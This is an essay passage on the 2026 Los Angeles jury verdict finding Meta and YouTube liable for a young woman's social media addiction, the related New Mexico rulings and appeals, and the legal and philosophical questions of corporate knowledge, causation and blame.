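In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first American lawsuit over addictive social media design to reach trial. According to The Indian Express's *Social media addiction trial* (2026), the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court papers, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said her addiction to them had led to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

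The Daily Journal reports that her lawyers argued the companies had chosen features to maximise how much children and teenagers engaged with the apps. They pointed to endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. Like the number of sessions, engagement is a proxy for an app's value to its users.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied in court that the company had sought more screen time. Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen’s addiction to social media* quotes him as saying, "If you make your product better, then people will use it more." That may be true, but people also use a product more when they find it hard to stop. A company that keeps whatever features raise use will therefore keep some that improve the product and some that make it hard to stop using, and it can't tell which are which from the usage figures.

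The lawyers focused on design because Section 230 of a 1996 federal law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. According to Hilbert, the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, distinguished decisions about publishing, which are protected, from decisions about design, which are not. She told the jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. had seen.

### Negligence, warnings and malice

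The jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. According to KSAT's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), it also found that the companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, to minors and failed to warn adequately. The Indian Express says that internal research and messages in evidence indicated that the companies knew of risks to younger users. Knowing of such risks is much more than knowing that every measure is imperfect.

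Failing to warn is a separate fault from choosing a bad design. A warning would have been cheap and might have helped parents decide whether to allow the apps. But it would have done little for a six-year-old, so a printed notice is not enough when a company learns that its design is dangerous to young children.

Finally, the jury found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In California, malice covers not only intent to harm someone but also despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, which is close to recklessness. The claimant must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence. Jurors did not have to decide whether any executive believed the company was acting wrongly, so a volitionist could accept every finding and still doubt that anyone at Meta or YouTube was to blame.

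The jury voted 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages and how to divide them, according to the Daily Journal. Nine votes were enough for a verdict.

The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent. It recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. According to WTOP News, one juror told reporters that some of the others had wanted a larger sum but worried about giving one young woman so much at once. The amounts are therefore a poor guide to how badly the jurors thought the companies had behaved.

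Dividing the compensation makes sense, but dividing the punishment in the same way treats blame as a fixed total.

### The dispute over causation

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for only about a minute a day on average. Her lawyers had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her troubles, but not that the apps were the only cause or even the main one.

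Meta's argument could mean that K.G.M. would have been just as ill without Instagram, in which case Instagram did not harm her. It could also mean that her home life made her more vulnerable to Instagram, but that would not excuse Meta, because any app with millions of young users will have many who are unhappy at home. YouTube's figure is a better defence against the complaint about endless feeds than against the complaint about autoplay on its longer videos. Nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have fared without either app, so the jurors had to infer it from testimony and records.

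On 9 June Judge Kuhl refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M., regardless of the content she saw there. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that the judge also found ample evidence for the punitive damages. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes the judge as writing that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harms to minors.

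Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and WTOP News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026). Meta says the case improperly circumvents Section 230 and constitutional free speech protections. If the appeals court agrees, the companies could win without showing that they took reasonable care. Such a ruling would change what they legally owe K.G.M., but it would not be evidence that they treated her well.

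### What a company knows

When jurors decide that a company knew something, they may be combining what many people knew. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes two ways courts have decided what a company knows. Under the identification doctrine, a company knows what the people who direct it know. Under the broader doctrine of collective knowledge, courts can combine facts known to different employees.

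The broader doctrine can attribute to a company knowledge that no single employee has. At the helpline, one analyst might know that repeat calls doubled in November, and a payroll clerk might know that the bonuses began that month. The company then has evidence of a serious problem, although neither employee has any reason to suspect one. It may be right to make the company pay, but to blame a manager for knowing, we would have to show that somebody had told her both facts. California limits this problem for punitive damages by requiring that an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice or approved it.

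Perrier would instead measure corporate knowledge by how quickly and reliably the company could have established a fact. The company's score for a fact is (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time), using the best search method available to it. Suppose the reference time is one hour. A computer search that takes a minute and is wrong 5 per cent of the time scores about 0.93. Reading paper files for 160 hours, with the same error rate, scores about 0.006. A court would treat the company as knowing the fact if the score reached a threshold, which would depend on the legal standard or on how much was at stake.

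This would be a useful way to decide what a company ought to have found out. Perrier suggests that a company's failure to run a quick, easy search could also support a finding of wilful blindness, the legal term for wilful ignorance. But a search takes just as long whether a manager deliberately avoided it or never thought of it, so the score can help to show negligence but not wilful blindness.

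A company could also lower its score by keeping bad records. Courts would need to treat that as a fault in itself, or the most disorganised companies would have the best defence.

### New Mexico and the later cases

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. It found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to young users, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta's fault was misrepresenting what it knew, so nobody had to propose a better design. A company that optimises a measure it knows to be harmful can commit the same wrong by telling customers there is no problem, even if it has no better measure.

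In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance. *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his finding that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that he also imposed monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications. Meta said it would appeal.

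But the judge thought that Section 230 and the free-speech clause barred him from ordering changes to infinite scroll or autoplay, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). These were two of the features at issue in Los Angeles. If both rulings stand, a company may have to pay people harmed by a feature that a court can't order it to remove.

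No second jury in Los Angeles has tested the K.G.M. findings. Meta settled with two more teenagers as the next trial was beginning (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026), and Snap followed in early November (CNA, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). In August, Meta had also agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every American state and territory, and to change how its apps work for teenagers. Companies settle both strong and weak claims, so these settlements are little evidence of fault.

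Two appeal courts ruled for social media companies in November. A California panel refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). New York's highest court then dismissed claims by survivors and victims' relatives over the 2022 shooting in which a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a Buffalo grocery store. They had argued that the design of several platforms addicted and radicalised users like him. The court held, by four votes to three, that his acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*).

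One judge in the majority, Caitlin Halligan, wrote that users directly harmed by an addictive design might have a claim, unlike people those users go on to hurt. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) quotes John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, objecting that the killer could then sue over his addiction while his victims could not.

That would be a strange result, but there is a reason for the distinction. Endless feeds are dangerous to teenagers because teenagers may be unable to stop scrolling, and a designer can foresee this without foreseeing a mass shooting. The dissenting judges would have let a jury decide whether mass shootings are now common enough to put the companies on notice. Philosophers who think a person must foresee a particular kind of harm to be responsible for it would side with the majority. Those who require only that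 the person think someone might get hurt have less reason to do so.

### Liability without blame, and blame without liability

Courts have long held people liable for failing to meet standards they may have been unable to meet. In the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, and it caught fire and burned them down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, however poor, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person. Menlove was probably to blame, since people had warned him repeatedly and he had said he would chance it. But the same rule would have applied to a man who couldn't understand the danger. Clarke and Sher would not blame such a man, because he lacked the capacity to notice the danger, though his neighbour's loss would have been the same.

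Liability can be fair without blame because somebody has to bear the loss. A manufacturer that profits from a product can insure against the harm the product causes and include the premium in its price, but an injured customer can't spread the loss this way. Employers likewise pay for many of their employees' mistakes, even when they chose and trained those employees carefully.

People can also be to blame when nobody can win damages from them. The helpline manager who ignored a serious risk during a mild winter injured no customers, so none can sue her for negligence. If a company recommends cruel videos to children because the videos hold their attention, the immunity in Section 230 may protect it from claims over the videos, but its managers can still be to blame for choosing to recommend them.

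Sometimes it is certain that a company harmed people, but nobody can tell which ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would become depressed anyway, and an app raises the number to 120, harming 20 of them. If their histories are otherwise alike, each of the 120 can show only a one-in-six chance that she would have been well without the app. Courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 120 could lose. Managers who knew the app was harming 20 teenagers would be no less to blame for not knowing which 20.

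Courts have solved part of this problem. Some women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, couldn't discover which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This approach works when the drug clearly caused the illness and only the maker is unknown, so it doesn't help a depressed teenager who can't show that any app made her ill.

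A public nuisance claim lets a state sue over harm to its young people as a group. In New Mexico, if Meta loses its appeal, $420 million of what it has to pay is for treatment. The state can spend that money on teenagers who need help without proving which of them Instagram harmed.
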